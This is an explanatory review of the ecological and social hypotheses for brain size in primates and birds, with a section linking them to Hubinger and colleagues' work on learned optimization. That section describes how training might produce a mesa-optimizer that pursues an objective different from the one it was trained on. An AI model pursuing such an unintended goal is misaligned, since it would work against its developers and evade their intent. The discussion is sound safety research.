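# Ecological and Social Explanations for Large Brains, and Their Counterparts in AI Training

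## What do the two hypotheses claim, and why compare them with AI training?

The ecological-intelligence hypothesis and the social-brain hypothesis are competing explanations for why some animals, primates above all, evolved brains much larger than their body size would predict. The first holds that finding, remembering and processing food selected for larger brains, while the second credits the demands of living in bonded or competitive groups. A third view, the cultural-intelligence hypothesis, holds that learning skills from others played the main role. Biologists have argued over these ideas for about half a century. AI researchers now face a related question. Training might produce a neural network that does its own searching or planning, and they want to know whether a wide variety of tasks or the presence of other agents pushes it in that direction.

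### The cost of a brain

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the energy a person takes in, as Dunbar noted in *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998). The brain's share is smaller in other animals, at 3–4% of resting metabolism (the energy a body uses while doing nothing) in most mammals and about 8% in monkeys and apes, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. In humans, the share is highest early in life, at roughly 87% of resting metabolism in a newborn and 44% in a five-year-old.

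Natural selection tends to shrink an organ that uses this much energy unless the organ provides enough benefit in return. An explanation of large brains therefore has to cover both energetic constraint, the limit set by the energy available to grow and run the brain, and cognitive demand, a problem in the animal's life that better information processing helps to solve. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, insist on separating the two. A richer diet may be necessary before a lineage can evolve a large brain, but it doesn't explain what the lineage gains from one. The ecological and social hypotheses are both claims about demand. Diet is hard to classify because food supplies energy for the brain, but getting food can also be a problem that requires better information processing.

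### Food as the problem

Katharine Milton began following monkeys on Barro Colorado Island, Panama, in 1974. Her Scientific American article *Diet and Primate Evolution* compares the island's howler monkeys and spider monkeys, which are about the same size, live in the trees, have simple stomachs and eat almost nothing but plants. Howlers rely on young leaves. They have a long, wide colon in which bacteria ferment the fibre, and food takes about 20 hours to start coming out. Spider monkeys rely on ripe fruit, which passes through in about four hours, and they have to keep finding more of it.

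Living on ripe fruit is hard in a tropical forest because trees of one species stand far apart and fruit at different times of year. Howlers tend to use one or two large fruiting trees a day, while spider monkeys often visit five, ten or more. An animal living this way benefits from remembering where the trees are, when each will have ripe fruit and the shortest route between them. Milton then looked up brain weights and found that the spider monkey's brain weighs about twice as much as the howler's. She proposed that selection had favoured the larger brain because it helped the monkeys maintain a diet of ripe fruit.

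Comparing spider monkeys with howlers cannot settle whether diet or social life explains larger brains, because the two species differ in both. Milton describes spider monkeys splitting into small, changeable parties to forage, so they have to recognise the members of their wider group and interpret calls about food from far away. Howlers travel together.

A wider test requires comparing measurable traits across many species. Clutton-Brock and Harvey (1980), in *Primates, brains and ecology*, compared brain size relative to body size with diet, breeding system and home range, the area an animal uses. Fruit-eating and a large home range served as proxies for the demands of mapping food in space and time, as Deaner (2000) explains in *Comparative tests of primate cognition*. Dunbar later separated three versions of the ecological idea. One holds that fruit is harder to keep track of than leaves,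 another that a large range requires a large mental map, and the third concerns extractive foraging, getting at food that is hidden or enclosed, such as termites in a mound. Rosati's 2017 review, *Foraging Cognition*, moved the discussion from brains to particular skills: spatial memory, decisions about value (whether to wait for a larger reward, whether to gamble) and the control needed to hold back a tempting response.

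Dunbar objected that primates that live mainly on leaves also have larger brains than other mammals, even though they don't obviously face a foraging problem that deer don't. Milton had offered an answer some years earlier: even leaf-eating primates are selective, choosing very young leaves or the low-fibre tips of older ones. It is less clear whether being that selective requires such a large brain.

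### Other animals as the problem

Stout, in *Human Brain Evolution*, traces the social explanation back at least to Jolly (1966), in *Lemur social behavior and primate intelligence*. Its best-known early statement is *The social function of intellect* (1976), by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. He began by observing that apes solve difficult reasoning problems in laboratories, yet seem to have little use for this ability in the wild. He had spent two months watching gorillas that had abundant food and few predators. Even chimpanzees' tool use looked to him like the product of trial and error or copying rather than invention. His argument relied on an absence of evidence, since he had not heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full reasoning powers on a practical problem, and field observers can miss rare events.

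Humphrey proposed that the hard problems come from other animals. Robinson Crusoe had to find food and shelter when he was alone on his island, but Humphrey thought life became really difficult for him when Man Friday arrived. Another animal may change its tactics in response to yours, and the evidence about what it will do next is ambiguous and quickly goes out of date. Humphrey compared this to chess. A player looking ahead has to consider several possible moves, several replies to each, and so on, which forms a decision tree starting from the present situation.

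Humphrey added a mechanism that the ecological account lacks, since a fruit tree does not become harder to find when the monkeys looking for it become smarter. Social rivals belong to the same breeding population. If outwitting others brings more offspring, the traits behind it spread, the average opponent gets cleverer, and the last generation's cleverness is no longer enough. Humphrey called this a ratchet and expected it to stop when settling social disputes took more time than animals could spare.

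Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten gathered this line of work in a 1988 book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*. Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell point out in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On* (2018) that the idea covered cooperation as well as the deceit and manipulation the book's title suggests. They also report that Byrne and Whiten had found more than one claim in Humphrey's essay. Social complexity might select for greater general intelligence or for better social cognition specifically. The difference matters for comparisons with AI because a system that is good only at predicting others is much narrower than a general planner.

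According to Stout, Dunbar's paper turned the idea into the consensus view. Dunbar needed a measure of social complexity that was available for many species, so he used group size. He admitted that it was crude, but the number of relationships to track rises quickly with group size. A group of 10 contains 45 pairs of animals, and a group of 50 contains 1,225.

Dunbar and Shultz have since distinguished the social-brain hypothesis from the Machiavellian hypothesis it grew out of. They question why animals would stay in a group if group life mostly meant being exploited. In their version, the problem is keeping the group together. Groups give protection from predators, but their members have different energy needs and want to feed, rest and travel at different times, a problem that gets worse as the group grows. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz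 and Dunbar, 2022) therefore describes the hypothesis as being about groups that stay together to solve ecological problems, so the "social" and "ecological" explanations are less separate than their names imply.

### Learning from others

The cultural-intelligence hypothesis has elements of both the ecological and the social explanations. Humphrey's essay describes how the researcher Geza Teleki tried to fish for termites the way chimpanzees do. Teleki could not work out in advance which probe to use, where to insert it or how to twiddle it, and he did best by copying an experienced chimpanzee named Leakey. Humphrey concluded that such skills need little intelligence, because an animal can pick them up from its elders. Supporters of the cultural hypothesis argue instead that if the most valuable skills are ones that no individual would readily invent, a brain that is good at learning them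 from others is worth the energy it uses.

The second step of the hypothesis is that selection on the mechanisms behind social learning also improves an animal's ability to learn alone, according to Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*. Species with more chances to learn from others should therefore become better at solving problems in general, even when tested alone. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* is broader and treats the brain as an organ for acquiring, storing and managing useful knowledge, whether the animal gets it from others or by itself.

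None of these views strictly rules out the others. Rosati argues that social and ecological pressures may have shaped different abilities, so one could better explain spatial memory and the other a different ability.

### Measuring a brain against a body

Larger animals generally have larger brains. Harry Jerison argued that part of any brain is taken up with running the body, and that the interesting quantity is whatever is left over. Relative brain size is brain size compared with what one would expect for an animal of that body size. Jerison's version of it, the encephalization quotient (EQ), is actual brain mass divided by expected brain mass. For mammals he took the expected mass, in grams, to be

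expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3)

A 65 kg person whose brain is 2% of their body weight has a 1,300 g brain. Raising 65,000 to the power 2/3 gives about 1,617, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain weight of 194 g. The person's EQ is 1,300 / 194, or about 6.7, which means their brain is about 6.7 times as heavy as the formula predicts for a mammal of that weight. For a 7 kg monkey, the expected brain weight is about 44 g. Howlers and spider monkeys are about the same size, so their expected brain weights are about the same, and a brain twice as heavy means an EQ about twice as high.

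EQ depends on the choice of reference line. A more serious weakness is that body size can change quickly in evolution while brain size lags behind, as Dunbar pointed out. If a lineage shrinks to half its body mass and keeps the same brain, its EQ rises by about 59% (2 to the power 2/3 is 1.59). Marmosets and tamarins, which descend from larger monkeys, are a likely example.

Dunbar preferred the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex (the outer layer associated with reasoning) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Stout objects that this ratio does not remove the effect of body size, because it tends to rise with total brain size, which rises with body size. Other researchers use absolute brain size because they reason that a 10% increase in capacity is worth more to a big computer than to a small one. Researchers have no agreed theoretical reason for choosing among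 these measures, and studies that use different ones can reach different answers from mostly the same animals.

### Why twenty species are not twenty data points

A correlation between diet and brain size across species can be weaker evidence than it looks, because related species may have inherited both traits from a common ancestor. For example, a chart of 20 monkey species might show ten leaf-eaters with small brains and ten fruit-eaters with large ones. If all ten leaf-eaters descend from one small-brained, leaf-eating ancestor and all ten fruit-eaters from one large-brained, fruit-eating ancestor, then brain size and diet diverged together only once, and the species inherited the result. Any other difference they inherited from the two ancestors, such as tail length, would correlate with brain size just as strongly.

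One remedy, called independent contrasts, is to compare the differences between related species instead of the species themselves. Howlers and spider monkeys share an ancestor, so their differences arose after their lineages split. The pair therefore provides one data point, a difference in diet matched with a difference in brain size. Other splits in the family tree provide more.

Phylogenetic regression keeps every species in the analysis but changes how much each one counts. An ordinary regression assumes that the points' distances from the fitted line are unrelated. A phylogenetic regression uses the family tree to predict how similar those distances should be, so ten close relatives that all sit above the line add much less evidence than ten species scattered across the tree would. In a common form, the expected correlation between two species is the share of their evolutionary history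 they have in common, multiplied by a number called lambda, which researchers estimate from the data. If two species share 80% of their history and lambda is 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.4. If lambda is zero, the method reduces to ordinary regression.

This fixes the counting, but it cannot be used to distinguish cause from effect or to separate traits that evolve together. In primates, diet, range, group size, body size and lifespan all vary together. Stout warns that when variables are correlated like this, the one researchers have measured most accurately will tend to look like the best predictor, whatever the true cause, so it is unsurprising that primate studies have produced conflicting results.

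### Optimizers that produce optimizers

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Engineers choose a measure of performance and run a training process, usually some form of gradient descent, that automatically changes the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction improves the score.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when such a process would produce another optimizer. They count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible parameters, and they call it the base optimizer. A trained network that also searches in this way is a mesa-optimizer (from a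 Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta"). Learned optimization is a looser term for any search, planning or learning that training produces inside a network.

Behaviour alone does not show whether a network is a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well, but it does no searching; its designer did that. Similarly, two networks might both get through a certain maze, one by repeating a stored sequence of turns and the other by examining possible paths and picking one that reaches the exit. They look identical on that maze, but only the second could solve a new one.

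The standard illustration is natural selection. To a first approximation, it favours organisms that pass on copies of their genes, directly or through relatives. Most organisms it has produced, such as plants, rely on fixed responses. Humans also form goals and work out how to reach them, which lets them do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion has taken place, states that humans are mesa-optimizers of natural selection. Their goals differ from the one they were selected for. People who decide not to have children, for example, pursue other aims at the expense of genetic success. Safety researchers worry that a network could likewise end up pursuing something other than what it was trained to do.

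Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the analogy to hold in detail, and offer it mainly as an illustration and a partial proof that mesa-optimizers can arise. They note that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets each parameter directly. They suspect that the indirect route favours compact, general solutions, and so favours optimizers. If so, the human case may make mesa-optimizers seem more likely to arise in deep learning than they are. There is also no direct counterpart to a growing brain, since engineers normally fix a network's size before training starts, but training can change the procedure the network runs.

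A finding about why animals evolved large brains could matter for AI because it might show which problems favour flexible cognition. Natural selection and gradient descent both keep what scores well, and neither looks ahead. Suppose flexible cognition had evolved repeatedly in separate lineages whose food was hard to find, and no more often in large groups than in small ones. That would suggest that fixed responses handle scattered, changeable food badly, and that training on problems with a similar structure might push a network towards flexible cognition too. If group life turned out to be the driver, training with other agents would deserve more attention. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture, in line with the ecological hypothesis, that varied tasks favour mesa-optimizers. In line with the social hypothesis, they conjecture that a network trained to predict humans, who are themselves optimizers,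 could reuse the same machinery to pursue its own objective. The inference from animals fails, though, if large brains mostly store more facts instead of searching better, or if gradient descent cannot reach the kind of solution that evolution reached.

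## Does diet or group living better predict brain size in primates?

### A correlation with group size

The best-known evidence for the social-brain hypothesis comes from Dunbar's 1992 paper, *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*. He plotted the neocortex ratio of 38 primate genera (sets of closely related species, such as the baboons) against average group size and found that the two rose together. When he plotted the ratio against the percentage of fruit in the diet, he found no trend. The anthropologist Alex DeCasien, who reprints both plots in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, recalls that they convinced her as a student, but she later led a study that challenged them.

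Dunbar also extended his line to the human neocortex ratio, which predicted a group size of about 150. People now call this "Dunbar's number" and often quote it as the number of relationships a person can keep track of. *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) repeated the calculation with more data and a correction for shared ancestry, and got 22, with a 95% prediction interval from practically zero to more than 300 million. This wide interval casts more doubt on the number 150 than on the correlation, because predicting the value for one species at the far end of the scale is much harder than detecting a trend across many.

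Dunbar took his neocortex sizes from measurements of separate brain parts that Stephan, Frahm and Baron published in 1981, which cover only a few dozen primate species. Researchers studying whole-brain size can use endocranial volume, the space inside the skull, which they have measured in many more species. Some of the later disagreement comes from this difference in data.

### A larger sample and a correlation with fruit

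DeCasien started from contradictory findings about mating systems. *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Brain Size in Primates* (Schillaci, 2006) found the largest relative brains in monogamous species, while Shultz and Dunbar (2007) found them in species where several males and several females mate within one group. Both results were treated as support for the social-brain hypothesis, but neither was a strong test of it, since one can argue either that keeping one partner takes intelligence or that managing many does.

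DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies typically had. They sorted diets into leaves, fruit, a mixture of the two, and omnivory, defined as eating animals as well as plants. They measured social life by group size, mating system and social system (whether a species lives alone, in pairs or in larger groups). In phylogenetic regressions that controlled for body size, diet predicted brain size, but none of the social measures did.

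Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters after correction for body size, according to KPBS's *What Gave Some Primates Bigger Brains?* (2017). Milton's spider monkeys and howlers, whose brains differ by a factor of two, are therefore an extreme pair. Omnivores had slightly larger brains than leaf-eaters but smaller ones than fruit-eaters. A simple version of the foraging argument would not predict that omnivores rank below fruit-eaters, because catching animals ought to be at least as demanding as finding fruit. DeCasien suggested that many of these omnivores eat insects, which may be as plentiful as leaves and as easy to collect. This explanation is plausible, but she proposed it after seeing the result.

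The researchers left humans out because our brains are exceptionally large and we have no single typical group size or mating system, as they explain in TheScienceBreaker's *Food for thought*. Their conclusion is therefore about variation among other primates and can't by itself explain the size of human brains.

### The same species with different field data

Fruit-eaters tend to range over larger areas than leaf-eaters, but DeCasien and colleagues did not include home range. Later in 2017, *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, by Powell, Isler and Barton, included it as a predictor, along with group size, leaf-eating, whether the species is active by day or by night, and whether it lives on the ground or in trees. They ran every analysis twice, using endocranial volumes from the same source but field data from two different compilations, one by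 Isler and the other by Nunn and van Schaik. Each compilation covered roughly a hundred species.

Body mass alone explained 77% of the variation in brain size in Isler's data and 73% in Nunn and van Schaik's. All five predictors together raised those figures only to 80% and 75%. Home range was the only one that was statistically significant in both datasets, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship. But the effect was small. Based on the slopes Powell and colleagues estimated, a home range ten times as large went with a brain about 6% larger in Isler's data and about 10% larger in Nunn and van Schaik's.

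They then compared models containing different combinations of predictors. Home range appeared in all of the seven best models. Group size appeared in two of them, both of which also included home range, diet and activity period.

These results seem to favor ecology, but they changed when Powell and colleagues cut both compilations down to the species they had in common. Leaf-eating was now the significant predictor in Isler's data, and home range was the significant predictor in Nunn and van Schaik's. The two analyses used the same species, brain volumes, family tree and statistical method, and differed only in the recorded diets, ranges, group sizes and habits.

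Group size and home range vary within a primate species, so field estimates of them vary too. Within one population of yellow baboons, group size ranged from 8 to 44. Across baboon populations and subspecies, estimates of group size differ about 20-fold and estimates of home range about 100-fold. A comparative study uses one number per species for each trait, and that number depends on which field sites the compiler used. Powell and colleagues therefore declined to call home range the true cause of differences in brain size, even though it was their most consistent predictor. They also could not separate its effect from those of diet and activity period.

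### How long a lineage has lived that way

Most of these studies used a version of phylogenetic regression in which brain size drifts at random along the branches of the family tree, while any effect of diet or social life appears at once. A lineage that switched to leaves a million years ago counts as just as much of a leaf-eater as one that switched 20 million years ago. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, objected that adaptation takes time. In their model each way of life has its own best brain size, and a lineage moves towards it gradually. Leaving random changes aside,

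remaining gap = starting gap × (1/2)^(time / half-life)

The half-life is the time a lineage takes to close half the gap between its current brain size and the best one. Among lemurs and their relatives, Grabowski and colleagues estimated from the data that eating leaves lowers the best brain size by 28%, with a half-life of 4.4 million years. A lineage with a 20 g brain that switched to leaves would evolve toward 14.4 g. Its brain would be about 17 g after 4.4 million years and about 15.6 g after 8.8 million (the model works with the logarithm of brain size, so the halfway point is slightly below the average). When the researchers changed only the evolutionary model, assuming random drift instead, the relationship between diet and brain size in these animals disappeared.

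Their main analysis covered 128 species and again used endocranial volume. The best model contained mating system, group size and diet, with diet divided only into strict leaf-eaters and all other species. Body mass alone explained 80% of the variation in brain size and the full model explained 87%, so the added predictors accounted for about a third of the variation that body mass did not explain.

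The largest well-estimated effect was social. Grabowski and colleagues compared species that live in mixed groups, where several males and several females mate, with species whose members live apart, each male's range overlapping those of several females. Over the 73 million years of their primate family tree, a lineage that had always lived in mixed groups would end up with a brain about three times as large for its body as one whose members lived apart. That estimate is about four times its standard error (the typical size of its error). Taking up a leaf diet had the opposite effect, leaving brains almost 50% smaller over the same span in species with mixed groups and 36% smaller in species whose members live apart. These two estimates are much less certain, as the first is barely larger than its standard error and the second is smaller than its own.

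The social effect is also uncertain because the shift to mixed groups coincides with a jump in brain size near the origin of monkeys and apes, and the animals on either side of that jump differ in other ways. For instance, all but one of the monkeys and apes in the sample are active by day, while many lemurs and lorises are nocturnal. Grabowski and colleagues tested a model containing only the unexplained jumps, and it fitted worse. Diet and mating system also accounted for 32% of the leftover variation among the 100 monkeys and apes alone. The social effect is therefore unlikely to be due entirely to that one early change.

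Group size did not support the social-brain hypothesis here. Doubling it was associated with a 2.7% smaller brain over the whole 73 million years, and the effect seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives. When Grabowski and colleagues conclude that sociality matters, they mean mating system, not group size.

They also interpret the diet result differently from DeCasien. Fruit was probably the ancestral diet of monkeys and apes, so the comparison suggests that brains shrank in lineages that switched to leaves, rather than growing in lineages that switched to fruit. One possible reason is that a large digestive system left less energy for the brain.

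### Why the studies disagree

Wartel and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the choice of brain measure. Using data on 40 species, they ran a regression for every possible combination of six common predictors, including the percentage of fruit in the diet and the number of females in a group. This gave 63 models, with each predictor appearing in 32 of them. They did this once for the whole brain and once for the neocortex. For four of the predictors, the table gives the number of models in which each was significant.

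| Predictor | Whole brain | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of fruit in diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Number of females in group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Lifespan | 26 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Rate of innovation | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

Analyses of whole-brain size usually supported fruit in the diet as a predictor, while analyses of neocortex size in the same species always supported the number of females in the group. In the best neocortex model, doubling the number of females was associated with a neocortex about 18% larger, which is a fair-sized effect. Wartel and colleagues still urge caution, because researchers have tested so many predictors on this small set of brains that some would appear significant by chance.

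The effects of diet and sociality don't divide neatly between whole brains and the neocortex. *Why big brains?*, a reanalysis with an updated family tree, found that every best-fitting primate model included measures of diet, but that two measures of sociality also correlated with whole-brain volume.

The choice of species also affects the result. Powell and colleagues restricted their data to the species that Stephan's team had measured, but kept using endocranial volume. The best models then included group size and leaf-eating in both compilations, and home range no longer improved the fit. They had reproduced the social-brain result without neocortex data, by using the species on which Dunbar had based it. They suggest that this sample may be biased in favour of the hypothesis, although a small sample also makes chance results more likely.

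Reanalyses of DeCasien's 2017 study show how a predictor can gain or lose significance when the data change. Wartel and colleagues first kept the study's brain data but added more field observations to its diet and group-size figures, and the effect of fruit was no longer significant. They then used the original diet and group-size figures with different brain data. Group size became significant, and diet was not. Each reanalysis made one change that a reasonable researcher might have made, and neither reproduced the 2017 paper's main result.

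Such reversals don't require large changes in the data; a few revised field counts could be enough. A regression coefficient counts as significant when it is at least roughly twice its standard error. In the best whole-brain model that Wartel and colleagues found, the coefficient for female group size was 0.108 and its standard error 0.049, a ratio of 2.2. If the coefficient had been 0.09 with the same standard error, the ratio would have been 1.8, and researchers following standard practice would have reported no effect of group size.

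Correlated predictors make the problem worse. If species with many females also tend to live longer, how much of the variation in brain size the regression attributes to each factor depends on what else is in the model. In the whole-brain models, the p-value for female group size ranged from 0.017 to 0.54 depending on which other predictors were included, and only values below 0.05 count as significant.

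It is also unclear which measure of sociality researchers should use. Group size is a poor proxy for the bonded relationships that Dunbar and Shultz emphasize, since a large, loose herd may have fewer of them than a small, stable troop. Mating system is a closer proxy, but its estimated effect can depend on which other variables the model includes. Among monkeys and apes, Grabowski and colleagues found the fastest brain growth in species that live in groups with a single breeding male and don't eat mainly leaves. When they left diet out of the model, a switch to single-male groups was instead associated with a 48% drop.

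### Dunbar's reply

Dunbar's central objection to DeCasien's study, as he told Smithsonian Magazine, is that diet is the constraint on brain size and sociality the cause, so the two were never rival explanations. He considers DeCasien's account nearly circular, because it has better food driving the evolution of larger brains so that primates could get better food. He also faulted the study for using whole brains when his own result concerned the neocortex.

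The charge of circularity is not quite fair. DeCasien distinguished the energy in fruit from the difficulty of finding it, and a slightly better diet and a slightly larger brain could each favour the other without circular reasoning. But Dunbar is right that a correlation with diet cannot show whether the energy or the difficulty of finding fruit was responsible. The same correlation would appear if group living created the need for a larger brain and fruit only supplied the energy for it.

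Powell and colleagues reasoned that if food matters only because it supplies energy, brain size should correlate more closely with diet than with home range. They found the reverse. But larger groups need more food and therefore more land, and Shultz and Dunbar point out that home ranges grow with group size. The correlation between brain size and home range could therefore partly reflect the effect of social life, which weakens the test.

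Shultz and Dunbar tried to reconcile the findings by combining 44 published analyses of primate brains. Sociality and cooperative behaviour were consistently associated with absolute brain volume, neocortex size and neocortex ratio, while diet was associated with relative brain size. This matches the pattern in Wartel and colleagues' models. However, many of the papers reported too little information for Shultz and Dunbar to calculate a common effect size, so they pooled p-values instead. Pooling works best when studies are independent, but many of these reused Stephan's brain data.

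Dunbar's more recent work treats group size as something species achieve, which itself needs explaining. *Structural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Group Cohesion in Primates* (Dunbar, 2024) argues that primates overcame the stresses of group life in steps. Chains of friendship link animals that rarely interact directly, changes in diet free up resources for bonding, and demanding social skills let an animal manage many weak ties. Dunbar thinks each solution lifted a "glass ceiling" on group size, which would explain why group sizes cluster around particular values.

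*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published this article with commentaries. In one, *Removing the glass ceilings*, Papadopoulos, Andrews and Michlich (2025) questioned whether large, stable groups are always beneficial, whether grooming is a good sign of cohesion, and whether lack of ability is the main reason groups stay small. The last objection matters most here. If some primates live in small groups because small groups suit their habitat, then group size is a poor measure of how much social complexity their brains could handle.

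In a November 2025 preprint, *What relative neocortex size tells us about social evolution*, Dunbar proposed that primate brains grew along two paths. In lineages that began living in pairs, the parts below the neocortex expanded, mainly because bodies grew and a heavy animal moving through trees needs a larger cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. In lineages that began living in groups, the neocortex expanded in three waves, each matching a step up in group size. If this is right, whole-brain volume combines two kinds of growth, only one of which had to do with group size, so we should expect it to correlate only weakly with group size.

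The most ambitious reply, *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, July 2026), returned to the old idea that bodies evolve first and brains catch up later. Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn had tested this idea in 1999 by comparing pairs of species. If brains lag, the larger-bodied species in a recently separated pair should have a brain that is small for its body, and the shortfall should be smaller in pairs that split longer ago. They found no such trend. Dunbar reran the analysis on the same brains with newer, genetic estimates of when the species split, and found a modest trend, with time since the split explaining about 20% of the variation. Among monkeys and apes, brains caught up and then kept growing past the size expected for the body.

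Dunbar found that differences in relative brain size between paired species correlated more strongly with differences in group size (r = 0.61) than with differences in fruit-eating (r = 0.42). The differences in brain size also tended to be larger when one species of a pair lived more on the ground, where there are fewer refuges from predators. He concluded that predators made larger groups necessary, that larger groups required larger brains, and that larger bodies and richer diets made it possible to support those brains.

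This account is coherent, but the evidence for its order of events is thin. The main analysis rests on about 25 pairs of species, all from Stephan's collection, the sample in which Powell and colleagues had already found that group size predicts brain size well. Dunbar prefers this sample because endocranial data often combine a brain from one population with a body weight from another, and body weight can differ by up to 50% between populations of the same species. That is a good reason, but the sample is still small and may not be representative of primates.

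Dunbar's average correlation of 0.93 within four "grades" of species pairs is also weaker evidence than it appears, because he formed the grades by sorting the pairs according to their distance from a sloping line. Sorting almost any scatter of points this way produces narrow bands along the line, so high correlations within the bands are close to guaranteed. The correlations with group size and fruit across the whole sample do not depend on this sorting.

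He tried to work out the causal order with path analysis, which fits a set of regressions to a diagram of possible causes. The only significant route ran from group size to brain size to body size. Diet was not in the diagram, so the analysis could not compare the two hypotheses. Powell and colleagues had warned that path analysis arranges correlations according to a causal theory and cannot identify the causes.

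### What the primate data support

The most broadly supported claim is that primates specialised for eating leaves have small brains for their body size. This pattern appears in the large samples of DeCasien and Grabowski, in some of Powell's analyses, and even in the restricted set of species in which group size is the better predictor. It doesn't establish that searching for fruit made brains grow, because it would also appear if leaf-eaters had lost brain tissue that their diet could no longer fuel or that they no longer needed.

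Group size is a poor predictor of whole-brain size once a study includes many species and controls for diet or range. It does predict neocortex size, but only in samples of about 40 species that have been reanalysed many times. Whole-brain studies don't refute this neocortex result, but supporters of the social-brain hypothesis haven't shown that it holds in a wider sample. The evidence from mating systems is harder to judge. Grabowski and colleagues found an effect of mating system where DeCasien had found none, even though they took most of their classification from her data. They also changed the evolutionary model and the way they classified diets, so it is unclear which choice produced the different result.

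Wartel and colleagues concluded that there is no empirical justification for singling out any of the hypotheses they examined as the main explanation for primate brain evolution. That seems right. After accounting for body size, all the ecological and social predictors together explained only another two or three percentage points of the variation in brain size in Powell's data and seven in Grabowski's. The predictors also overlap so much that dividing the credit among them is partly guesswork. DeCasien and Dunbar both accept that diet and social life shaped primate brains together, but they disagree about which created the need for larger brains and which made it possible to support them.

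More regressions on the same animals are unlikely to settle the question. Measuring the neocortex in the hundred or more species for which only endocranial volumes are available would show whether Dunbar's correlation holds across primates or only in Stephan's collection. Field records of which animals bond with each other, rather than group sizes, would test the version of the social-brain hypothesis that its supporters now defend.

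## Do the same predictors hold in birds, carnivores, whales and octopuses?

Primates are a single branch of the animal family tree, and much of the variation in their brain size may go back to a few early changes. Birds, carnivores, whales and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) evolved large brains separately. If eating fruit or living in groups generally favours a bigger brain, the same relationship should appear in some of these animals.

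### Birds: how they feed, not what they eat

The largest comparison, Hardie and Cooney's (2022) *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, used 1,886 bird species, more than ten times as many as most primate studies. It treated diet (what a bird eats) separately from foraging niche (how it gets its food). For example, two insect-eaters can have the same diet but different niches if one picks insects off leaves and bark (gleaning) and the other darts from a perch to catch them in the air (sallying).

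The study measured social life by how strongly mates bond, whether other adults help at the nest, and whether the birds defend a territory. It also included developmental mode, which ranges from altricial species, whose chicks hatch helpless, to precocial species, whose chicks can soon fend for themselves.

Hardie and Cooney removed each predictor from the full model in turn and checked how much worse the model became. They scored models by AIC, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms, and took a worsening of more than 2 points as evidence that the removed predictor mattered.

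| Predictor removed | Loss in AIC points | Share of remaining variation it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental mode | 17.9 | 1.0% |
| Foraging niche | 15.3 | 1.3% |
| Bond between mates | 13.0 | 0.9% |
| Territoriality | 6.0 | 0.5% |
| Cooperative breeding | 1.4 | 0.2% |
| Migration | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| Diet | −4.6 | 0.3% |

The negative number for diet means that the model improved without it. Fruit-eating birds do not have reliably larger brains than other birds, so the best-known ecological result from primates does not hold in birds. Foraging niche does matter, since gleaners have brains about 7% larger than salliers after correction for body size. Hardie and Cooney suggest that some ways of feeding demand finer motor skills, which is a different ecological explanation from Milton's idea that monkeys need to remember where and when trees fruit.

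Two of the social predictors passed the threshold, but the results do not match the social-brain hypothesis, which predicts that brains get larger from solitary to weakly bonded to strongly bonded species. Weakly bonded species had brains about 6% smaller than solitary species, and strongly bonded species did not differ clearly from solitary ones.

Strongly territorial birds had brains about 4% larger than those of non-territorial birds. Hardie and Cooney think this suggests that competition requires more brainpower than cooperation, since bird groups often consist of relatives who help each other. That would fit Humphrey's account of outwitting rivals better than Dunbar's account of holding a group together. But a bird that holds a territory all year also has to know it well, so the result could reflect spatial memory as much as social skill.

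All of these effects are small, and they vary between groups of birds. When Hardie and Cooney analysed 13 groups separately, foraging niche predicted brain size in three of them, including parrots and woodpeckers. The bond between mates and territoriality also each predicted it in three groups. None of the seven predictors did so among ducks and geese, hawks and eagles, or honeyeaters and their relatives. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each group contained only 37 to 194 species and testing seven predictors in 13 groups makes 91 tests. Species within a group may also live too similarly for an effect to show.

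### Pair bonds

The best evidence for a social explanation in birds comes from *Social bonds in birds are associated with brain size* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2010), which examined the stability of relationships instead of group size. Across 135 species, birds that form pair bonds, share parental care and keep stable relationships had larger brains for their body size, even after the analysis controlled for developmental mode.

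Shultz and Dunbar also tried to work out the order in which these traits evolved by testing whether a change in one depends on the state of another. They concluded that care by both parents came first and allowed chicks to hatch helpless, which then allowed larger brains to evolve. In their view, strong pair bonds go with large brains because partners must cooperate and negotiate to raise such demanding young.

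This order of events supports the idea that shared care made large brains possible. It does not show that large brains evolved to deal with a partner, because two parents can also bring a chick more food than one.

The two bird studies are hard to reconcile. If Shultz and Dunbar are right, the species that Hardie and Cooney class as "solitary", in which one parent raises the young alone, should have had the smallest brains. Hardie and Cooney's result deserves more weight because they had 14 times as many species and included ecological predictors. But their measure of bonding is crude. They counted a species as highly social if mates stay together all year or seldom "divorce" between breeding seasons, and they acknowledge that this may miss much of what makes social life complicated.

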